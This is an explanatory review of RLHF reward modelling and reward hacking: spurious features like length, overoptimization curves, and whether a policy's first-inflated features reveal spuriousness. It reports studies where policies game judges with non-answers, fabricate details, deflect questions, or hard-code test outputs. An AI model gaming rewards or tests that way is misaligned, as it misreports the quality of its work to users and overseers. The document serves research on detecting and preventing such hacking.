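# Policy optimization pressure as a signal of which reward features are spurious

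## What is a spurious reward feature, and what does a policy do with one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness or tact, which are hard to write down as a rule but which a reader can usually recognise when comparing two answers. They collect many such comparisons and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model, called the policy, until its answers score well with the reward model.

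Lambert (2025) calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some features that raise the reward make an answer better, while spurious features tended to accompany good answers in the comparison data but don't improve an answer themselves. The best-studied spurious feature is extra length. The reward combines both kinds of feature into a single number, so training the policy on it increases both.

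### Two models and a penalty

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Most later work uses a variation of this method. Contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, producing the supervised fine-tuned model, or SFT policy. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the SFT policy so that the reward model would score its answers higher.

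The reward model learns from pairs. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, a reward model $r_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ under the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons (1952). If the two answers have equal scores, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by one point, the probability is 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and a raw reward of 3.2 has no meaning on its own.

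The loss depends on which answer annotators preferred, but not on why. Suppose careful annotators prefer informative answers, and informative answers are usually longer. A reward model that adds a little to the score for every extra word will then predict their choices fairly well, and its loss will fall whether or not it has learned to recognize informative answers.

The policy then trains on the score, under a penalty:

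$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the policy's average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the SFT policy and is zero when the two are the same. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the divergence is penalized. OpenAI added the penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model.

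This objective has an exact solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use as the basis of their analysis:

$$\pi^{\star}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose the SFT policy writes two answers of equal quality equally often, and the reward model gives the longer one half a point more. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy writes the longer answer about 2.7 times as often. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 148. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows that optimization pressure amplifies a small reward error exponentially. The penalty also doesn't depend on the source of the reward, so half a point for padding has the same effect as half a point for a correct fact.

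### Genuine and spurious features

Genuine and spurious features differ in how a response's true quality would change if one property changed and everything else stayed fixed. When the proxy reward (whatever score the policy trains on) favors a feature, that feature is genuine if more of it improves quality and spurious if more of it leaves quality unchanged or lowers it. A property that the proxy ignores is irrelevant, and training gives the policy no reason to produce more of it.

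*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes spurious features with a causal model. An answer has causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. True quality depends only on the question and the causal attributes, so once those are fixed, the spurious attributes give no further information about it. Lamparth and colleagues define spurious features more cautiously, relative to a particular collection of responses. A feature is spurious in that collection if, given the prompt and all the other features, expected true reward does not depend on it. This definition requires no intervention, but as a result it sometimes misclassifies mixed cases. Their example is length, which involves several mechanisms at once. When length correlates with true quality in the collection, the definition may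 classify it as genuine.

Length is a mixed feature. If someone asks for an explanation and gets a one-line reply, adding the missing steps improves the reply, but adding a paragraph that restates the question does not. One could say that the steps made the reply better and the extra words were only needed to state them, but a reward model that responds to word count rewards both additions alike.

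Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from response length. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. They then sorted responses by length into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or a piece of one) and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket, to find how much of the gain did not come from longer answers.

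| Dataset | Mean tokens before PPO | Mean tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain left at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (answers to open questions) | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| RLCD (conversation) | 59 | 94 | 27% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 | 257 | 53% |

Stack looks better partly because its SFT answers were already close to the length limit, so there was little room to grow.

The problem came mostly from the reward models. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data for length, the correlation dropped to −0.13, and the reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%. Guessing gets 50%, so most of the model's advantage over chance had apparently come from length.

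Singhal and colleagues also trained a policy without the reward model, rewarding it only for approaching a target length. Simulated annotators preferred its WebGPT answers to the SFT policy's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. The annotators were themselves language models, and the paper warns of length bias in this metric, but one control suggests that length alone doesn't explain the result. Picking the longest of eight SFT samples produced longer answers than the length-only training did (141 tokens against 118), yet those answers won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy made its answers longer by writing more descriptively. If so, rewarding a spurious feature also improved quality somewhat, which makes spurious and genuine features harder to tell apart by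 outcomes than the definitions suggest.

Developers have since tried to remove the length bias from reward models, with mixed results. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can be padded from about 170 words to about 480 and remain correct. An older model did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length but favoured correct answers once they were padded. Several newer models tended to prefer a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one, so for them brevity has become the spurious feature.

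Length inflation still occurs in policies. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that under GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the average answer of the model Qwen3-8B on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The extra length was unnecessary on that benchmark, since a modified reward that discouraged needless length raised the score from 77.2 to 92.8 while answers stayed at 1,178 tokens.

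### How proxy and gold scores separate

Judging that a policy has gone wrong requires a gold reference, which is any measure of true quality that is independent of the proxy reward, such as human labels, a program that checks answers, or expert criteria. An exploit is a response that scores high on the proxy and low on the gold reference. Reward hacking happens when training on an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true measure.

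*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Under its definition, a proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank the policies in the same order. Almost any useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle, and the practical question is how far training can go before it lowers the true reward.

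Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured that distance. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human labelers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

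The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, peaked, and then fell, which is the pattern researchers call overoptimization. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, simple formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the early rate of improvement, and $\beta$ is the rate at which errors in the proxy reduce that improvement. This $\beta$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty coefficient above. For best-of-$n$, the peak comes at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and past $d=\alpha/\beta$ the policy is worse than it was at the start. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then successfully predicted results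 up to $n=60{,}000$.

Gao and colleagues found that changing the strength of the KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, so the penalty worked like early stopping, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that random noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline in the gold score. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, some of the optimization pressure would be wasted on noise, but the gold score would still rise with the proxy. The decline therefore requires a systematic error, and they illustrate two likely causes with answer length. Longer answers may always be better among the responses the reward model saw in training, but not among those the policy now produces. Or informativeness may cause both length and quality, so that making answers longer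 does not improve them. They think the first cause accounts for most of the decline.

The gold reference was itself a reward model, so the experiment did not measure the further gap between labels and what people want. Later work has reproduced the rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the gold reward. Adding a length correction did not fix the problem there and may have made it worse.

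*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when the reward came from a judge, a language model that grades responses against written criteria, instead of a trained reward model. Qwen3-8B was trained on medical questions and graded every 20 steps by both the training judge and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A training judge that was merely lenient by a constant amount could not produce this, because the two scores would then rise and fall together.

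Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the gain from optimization depends on the amount of preference data. They repeated the Gao set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In both their theory and their fits, the best attainable gold gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the theory, squaring the size of the dataset multiplies the gain by only about 1.4. Collecting more preferences therefore improves the gain only slowly, at least for best-of-$n$ and a related reweighting method. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested this with policy training.

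Optimizing an imperfect proxy can also make true performance improve steadily or decline immediately, instead of rising and then falling, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviours that optimization favours (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). *Better Call Reward* (2026) found something close to immediate decline in a legal reasoning model. Accuracy on held-out questions was 50% at training step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. By the end of training, 141 of 320 test answers had changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

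### The features nobody listed

Length is an easy case because it is well known, and a developer can measure it, penalize it and check the result. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward while training a small Llama model with GRPO. Answers got shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty. The optimization pressure had moved from length to another feature that the reward model also favored.

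Some spurious features are hard to anticipate. In one case study from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had learned to score apologies highly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, put more and more goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. The source was a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing creature words. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, and the habit then spread to responses without it. The models had also picked up the habit with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most of their mentions of frogs were legitimate.

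Preference data cannot show which features are spurious, because many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, and some of them reward the spurious feature. Srivastava and colleagues also assume that spurious attributes are mostly unknown and far more numerous than causal ones. They therefore list the causal attributes instead, with a language model's help, and train the reward model to respond to those and ignore the rest. This list is shorter than a list of spurious attributes would be, but somebody still has to get it right.

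Other methods start from the policy. Optimization pressure finds whatever the reward model rewards, including features that no developer thought to look for. OpenAI found the goblin reward this way, though late. After the word became more common, the company compared training outputs that contained it with outputs that did not, to see which reward signal favoured the ones that did. Adversarial training of reward models uses this pressure routinely, collecting the policy's high-scoring failures and training the reward model to give them lower scores. These methods all treat inflation, the growth of a feature during training, as grounds for suspecting that feature.

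## Why suspect a feature that rises cheaply under optimization?

The suspicion rests on a short argument about effort:

1. Under optimization pressure, a policy raises fastest the features that bring the most reward per unit of effort.
2. Genuine quality is usually hard to improve, so effort spent on it brings reward slowly.
3. Spurious features that the proxy pays for are usually easy to produce.
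4. Therefore, the feature that rises first and fastest is probably spurious.

Whether a feature that is easy to raise under optimization is probably spurious depends on how common such features are among the genuine and the spurious ones. In an invented example, suppose 70% of the features that a proxy rewards are genuine, and that 20% of the genuine features and 80% of the spurious ones are easy to raise. Then 63% of the features that are easy to raise are spurious, even though most features are genuine. If only 40% of the spurious features are easy to raise, the share falls to 46%, and being easy to raise is no longer a good reason by itself to treat a feature as spurious.

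### Reward per unit of effort

The first premise follows from a simple model. Let the reward be a weighted sum of features. One unit of feature $j$ adds $w_j$ to the reward and costs $c_j$ units of effort, and the policy has a total budget $B$. It chooses increases $\Delta_j \ge 0$ to solve

$$\max_{\Delta}\ \sum_j w_j\Delta_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j c_j\Delta_j \le B.$$

The effort spent on feature $j$ is $e_j = c_j\Delta_j$. The reward gained is then $\sum_j (w_j/c_j)\,e_j$, so each unit of effort on feature $j$ raises the reward by $w_j/c_j$. The total gain is at most $B$ times the largest ratio, and spending the whole budget on the feature with that ratio reaches this limit. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) derives the same rule for people who change their own features to raise a score from a regression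 model.

Suppose each unit of correctness adds 1.0 to the reward and takes 4 units of optimization effort, while each unit of length adds 0.5 and takes 1 unit of effort. With 8 units of effort, the policy could gain two units of correctness, for a reward of 2, or eight units of length, for a reward of 4. Optimization therefore increases only length, although the reward weights correctness twice as heavily. If the extra length is spurious, quality doesn't improve.

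If the reward weight of length drops to 0.2, the whole budget moves to correctness. Length still takes a quarter as much effort to raise as correctness, but its ratio of weight to effort is now 0.2, against 0.25 for correctness. A feature's rise is therefore evidence of a high ratio of weight to effort, which can come from a large reward weight as well as from low effort.

The all-or-nothing outcome comes from assuming that every unit of a feature takes the same effort. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) instead assumes diminishing returns and lets the required effort differ between features ("formatting is cheap; factual accuracy is expensive"). A policy then divides its effort so that the last unit of effort spent on each feature adds the same reward. If each feature in the example grows with the square root of effort, length gets 80% of the effort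 and correctness gets 20%. Both features rise, but length rises more.

Wang and Huang compare this policy with an ideal one that has the same total effort to spend but maximizes true quality. The comparison exposes a weakness in the argument, because the ideal policy also favors features that are easy to increase. It would also put 80% of its effort into length if readers valued length at 0.5 per unit, and none if they didn't value it at all. The policy trained on the proxy behaves the same way in both cases, so the growth of length can't distinguish them. Wang and Huang's own index of distortion doesn't include how easy a feature is to increase. It divides the weight that drives the policy's behavior by the weight the developer truly places on the feature, which someone has to find out from experts or users.

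The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument in terms of compression. When a reward model reduces many criteria to one number, some easily measured traits survive, such as verbosity and deferential formatting. The survey calls these "survivor features". Optimization then amplifies them because producing them is easier than improving the reasoning.

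This account makes two separate claims, one for each half of the ratio. The first is that a feature gets its reward weight by surviving compression, and the second is that the feature takes little effort to produce. The survey explains well why length gets reward weight. People find complex answers hard to judge and take length as a sign of thoroughness, and a single score can represent length more easily than concision. The survey also compares how much effort features take to produce, but doesn't measure it.

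### What a language model pays

Effort is a metaphor here, because a language model uses about as much computation on a word of padding as on a word of proof. A feature is harder to increase the further it lies from what the policy already does, and the KL penalty makes this precise.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied why training on human preferences makes models agree more with users' false beliefs, but their result covers any feature. Under light optimization pressure, a feature rises in proportion to its covariance with the reward among the starting policy's responses. For a feature that a response either has or lacks, the change in its frequency is approximately

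$$\frac{1}{\beta}\;p(1-p)\,(\bar r_1-\bar r_0),$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient, $p$ is the feature's starting frequency, and $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards of responses with and without it.

Suppose half of the SFT policy's responses contain padding, which adds 0.5 to the reward, and 2% of its answers to some hard question are correct, which adds 1.0. With $\beta=1$, the formula gives a rise of about 12.5 percentage points for padding and 2 for correctness. Padding rises about six times as fast for half the reward because the policy already produces it often enough for training to reinforce it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is also small when nearly every response already has a feature, so a feature can fail to rise because it is already so common.

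The feature that is easier to produce rises first, but the harder one catches up under enough optimization pressure. In the exact solution to the penalized objective, if nothing else affects the reward, training multiplies the odds of each feature by $\exp\big((\bar r_1-\bar r_0)/\beta\big)$. With $\beta = 1$, padding goes from 50% to 62% and correctness from 2% to about 5%. Under the heavier pressure of $\beta = 0.125$, both reach about 98%.

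Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems whose prompts leaked the answer. Some prompts gave the answer directly, while others gave a calculation of one to three steps, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. With the direct leak, the policy reached nearly full reward within a few training steps. Each added step of calculation slowed the rise, but every condition ended near full reward. The policy was exploiting the leak in every condition, so a feature that rises slowly can still be spurious.

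In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often a policy initially produced a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepted it to predict which of the judge's flaws the policy would exploit first.

### Does genuine quality rise last?

The second premise, that quality is hard to improve, depends on the task. A shortcut has little advantage when the honest answer is easy to find. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle at five levels of difficulty. Each game contained planted ways to cheat, including a hidden solution. For most models and games, cheating became more frequent as the game became harder. This was during testing rather than training, but Lyu and colleagues found something similar in training, where policies exploited their judges only on hard prompts.

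The premise also depends on the stage of training. The survey itself says that high proxy reward goes with genuine quality early on, which sits awkwardly with the claim that the first things to rise are spurious. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured this. They trained policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters against reward models of the same size, and used the average of two much larger reward models as the gold reference. Their "capture index" is the share of the proxy gain that the gold gain does not match:

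$$\mathrm{CI} = 1-\frac{\Delta\,\text{gold}}{\Delta\,\text{proxy}}.$$

In one run the index was 0.07 at step 50 and 0.39 at step 600, and the gold score stopped improving around step 370. So the first gains were almost entirely real, at least as measured by the gold models. The policy was small and had just finished supervised fine-tuning, and it probably had plenty of easy improvements left to make.

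Formatting followed the same course. Wang, Du and colleagues removed the formatting from responses and rescored them to see how much of the mismatch between proxy and gold reward it explained. At step 100, removing it increased the mismatch, so the gold models valued formatting more than the proxy did. By step 600, formatting accounted for 35% of the mismatch. Formatting was apparently useful early in the run and mostly wasted by the end, which is a serious problem for any rule that labels features by how early they rise. It is better to look after the gold score has levelled off, but finding that point requires a gold score.

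The same experiments support the first premise much better. One reward model gave higher scores to invented details than to honest uncertainty, and the policies trained on it made up details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions. Another reward model came to give higher scores to deflection, and its policies left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. Agreement with users' mistakes did not increase under either reward model. Neither model penalized it, but neither gave it extra reward. Agreeing is also easy, so ease alone was not enough to make a behavior spread.

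### When a cheap signal is still informative

The argument for suspecting features that rise easily under optimization appeals partly to the intuition that signals are more trustworthy when they are harder to produce. Economists have studied this intuition since Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which a signal's informativeness depends on how its cost differs between good and bad types.

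In Spence's example, an employer can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. Applicants in one group are worth 1 to the employer, and those in the other are worth 2. A quantity $y$ of education costs a less productive applicant $y$ and a more productive applicant $y/2$, in money, time and strain. Education doesn't make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ of education and 1 to everyone else.

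Education is worthwhile for the less productive group only if $2-y^*>1$, and for the more productive group only if $2-y^*/2>1$. So when $y^*$ is between 1 and 2, only the more productive group gets educated, and the employer's belief is correct. At $y^*=1.5$, a less productive applicant would net 0.5 with education and 1 without it, while a more productive one nets 1.25 instead of 1.

Education separates the two groups because of its differential cost, the gap between what the signal costs the better type and what it costs the worse one. If education costs both groups $y/2$, everyone gets educated at $y^*=1.5$ and the employer learns nothing. If it costs both groups $y$, nobody gets educated and the employer again learns nothing. But if education becomes ten times cheaper for everyone, at $y/10$ and $y/20$, it still separates the groups as long as the employer sets $y^*$ between 10 and 20.

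Spence notes that a cost difference is necessary but not sufficient for education to work as a signal. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would not separate the groups, and three would cost too much even for the more productive applicants. Education might also stop working as a signal if it raised productivity so much relative to its cost that everyone invested heavily in it.

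The same reasoning applies to responses, with correct and wrong answers in place of the two groups. Suppose a proxy adds 1.0 to the reward for each feature below. The effort needed to produce each feature is in the same units, and its values are invented for illustration.

| Feature | Cost to a correct answer | Cost to a wrong answer | Answers that gain by adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | 0.2 | 0.2 | Both |
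| 300 extra words | 0.8 | 0.8 | Both |
| Substituting the answer back into the equation | 0.2 | 3.0 | Correct only |

The substitution has a high cost for a wrong answer because the arithmetic has to be faked to come out right. A test based on low cost would flag the tone and the substitution but not the extra words, so it would be wrong about the substitution and the extra words. Differential cost is zero for the tone and the extra words and 2.8 for the substitution, so it identifies the only feature that carries information about correctness. Even the substitution is informative only while the bonus stays between 0.2 and 3.0. With a bonus of 4, faking the arithmetic becomes worthwhile.

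A developer could estimate how hard a feature is to produce from how rare it is. Let the difficulty of a feature be $\ln(1/p)$, the KL divergence needed to make every response have a feature that began at frequency $p$. If 60% of good responses and 20% of bad ones have the feature, the difficulties are 0.51 and 1.61. The difference, 1.10, is $\ln 3$, and seeing the feature multiplies the odds that a response is good by 3. In general, the difference in difficulty equals the log of the factor by which seeing the feature multiplies those odds.

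Optimization pressure then makes the feature weaker evidence of a good response. Suppose training multiplies the odds of the feature by 20 in both good and bad responses. It now appears in 97% of good responses and 83% of bad ones, so seeing it multiplies the odds that a response is good by only 1.16. A reward model that learned from the original responses was right to use the feature, and its mistake appears only after a policy has trained against that reward model.

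Something similar happened to job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before large language models became widespread, workers who tailored their proposals to the job tended to put in more effort and complete the work successfully. Tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Once language models made tailored writing easy for everyone, employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply, and tailoring stopped predicting whether a hired worker would finish the job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after a large online labor platform introduced an AI writing tool. Employers turned to workers' past job records,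 which a writing tool can't produce.

Tailored proposals had presumably always been easy for good workers to write, and they lost their value when they became easy for other workers too.

### What must be true for inflation to count as evidence

For the rise of a feature to be good evidence that it is spurious, several things have to hold:

- The reward for that feature caused the rise. Training raises anything that accompanies high-scoring responses, including traits that the reward model ignores. Removing the feature from a response and scoring it again, as Wang, Du and colleagues did with formatting, is a reasonable check.
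- The comparison with other features allows for where each one started. A feature present in half of all responses will usually outrun one present in 2%, whatever either does for quality.
- Genuine improvement was the more expensive route at the time. This is more plausible on prompts that the policy finds hard, and after it has made the easy gains.
- The feature costs good and bad responses about the same. In practice, it should rise among bad responses at least as much as among good ones.
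- Adding the feature does not itself improve a response. Equal cost is not enough to establish this, because clear paragraphs are as easy to add to a wrong answer as to a right one, and they make both easier to read. Settling the point takes a controlled change to the feature and a gold reference.

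## Which features does a policy inflate first, and does the order reveal which are spurious?

Testing whether the order in which features rise reveals anything about them requires knowing beforehand which features are worthless and how strongly the proxy rewards each one. Two 2026 studies met this requirement. Lyu and colleagues planted worthless answers in a policy's fine-tuning data, then trained the policy against judges that accept some of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the flaw in the judge instead. In both studies the order was fairly predictable. It depended on how often the policy already produced a feature and whether the feature tended to come with good answers, neither of which measures how spurious a feature is.

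### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues used GRPO to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The only reward came from a judge that compared each answer with the correct one. Some judges of this kind accept responses that don't answer the question, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The study covers 14 such patterns.

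A judge's flaw affects training only if the policy produces the pattern and the judge then accepts it. Lyu and colleagues call the expected number of such events per training step the pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, and $\hat p$ is the pattern's propensity, the share of the starting policy's responses that consist of the pattern. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer.

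In one run, the policy started with two planted patterns. In 2.13% of its responses it claimed that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted this claim on 61% of problems. In 0.59% of its responses it declared the answer provable from unnamed theorems, and the judge accepted that on 90% of problems. Each step used 256 responses, so the exposures were

$$256\times 0.0213\times 0.61\approx 3.33 \quad\text{and}\quad 256\times 0.0059\times 0.90\approx 1.36.$$

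The policy exploited the algorithms claim first, which is consistent with its exposure, although the false-positive rate alone would have suggested the theorems claim. This happened at step 60. A curve fitted to earlier runs had predicted step 82, with a 90% window from 44 to 153. On that curve, doubling the exposure roughly halves the time until an exploit takes hold, as expected if an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewards before it spreads. In the main experiment, each exploit had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by the time it took hold.

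The patterns had to be planted because the original policy almost never produced them. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the 14 patterns. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. They made three versions of this data, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. This design varies the policy's propensity to produce each pattern while holding the judge's false-positive rate fixed.

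They recorded every exposure before training, then ran GRPO for 300 steps against seven judges. They counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs.

| Predictor | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
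| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing scores 0.5. Lyu and colleagues computed it over 24 of the runs. The false-positive rate scores nearly as well as exposure because a pattern that the judge rejects can't spread. Exposure is better at predicting which accepted pattern will win. In 5 of the 12 runs, the winner had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

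In six further runs, only two patterns were present, at 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different winners, and exposure was right in all six runs. The evidence still comes from one small policy, artificially seeded with known exploits.

All 14 patterns were spurious by design, so the experiment ranked spurious features only against one another. Exposure does not distinguish spurious features from genuine ones. Before fine-tuning, the policy solved about 17% of the harder problems. If the judge accepts nearly all correct answers, the same multiplication gives correct answers an exposure of roughly 40 per step, more than ten times that of the winning exploit in the example. A developer who ranked all features by exposure would then put correctness first.

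### Hard prompts and accurate judges

All the exploitation occurred on the hard problems, those the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some patterns on the easy problems stayed flat with exposures as high as 9.4, nearly three times that of the winner in the example.

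The cause is GRPO's comparison within groups. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight responses, each accepted response receives an advantage (the signal that tells training how strongly to reinforce it) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

Early in training, the judges accepted about 21% of responses on hard prompts, which gives an accepted response an advantage of 1.8. On easy prompts they accepted about 64%, which gives 0.7. A pattern also becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the average response in its group. A claim accepted 61% of the time is far above average on hard prompts but not on easy ones, where honest attempts usually succeed. The same policy can therefore inflate a feature under the same judge on hard prompts but not on easy ones.

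A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reported that a judge with strong accuracy on a fixed test set became compromised during reinforcement learning, after which training collapsed. Lyu and colleagues reran that judge alongside the model it was fine-tuned from. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate (0.979 against 0.933), yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original model in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Test sets of ordinary answers contain hardly any lone brackets, so this flaw barely affects a judge's accuracy.

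Judge accuracy still matters on the whole. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a judge that agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time with one that agreed 92% of the time. The more accurate judge reduced exploitation but did not end it.

### The first exploit is not always the last

When Lyu and colleagues repeated the worked example with another random seed, the claim about algorithms again rose first, at step 50. The claim about theorems began rising 20 steps later and had replaced it by step 300. The same happened in both runs with a different pair of patterns. Early in training most of a group's responses fail, so any accepted pattern beats the average. Once the first exploit fills most of the group, the average rises to that exploit's own acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can gain. In the original run the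 claim about theorems had vanished from the policy's responses by then, so it could not gain.

Patching one exploit may also just lead to another. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the pattern that had won before, and a different pattern took over with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

Propensity is also less decisive when the training recipe changes. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems with known loopholes, such as a test function that the policy could write itself, and measured the training step at which half of all responses cheated. Policies that cheated more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach that step. For the same starting policy, the step varied with the learning rate, the number of responses sampled per prompt and the order of the prompts. Prompt orders selected with a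 simulator delayed it by 96.6% on average compared with ordinary orders. Chance also mattered, since estimating the typical step for five runs from five other runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%.

These results mostly fit with exposure. Sampling more responses raises $N$, and Deng and colleagues found that it made cheating start earlier. However, they compared runs with different recipes, whereas exposure ranks patterns that compete within one run under the same recipe. One of their observations is evidence against any simple ranking by frequency. When the policy could see some of the tests, it often wrote ordinary faulty programs that happened to pass them, and much more rarely wrote programs with the expected outputs typed in, yet the typed-in outputs eventually dominated.

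### Planting a bias in the judge

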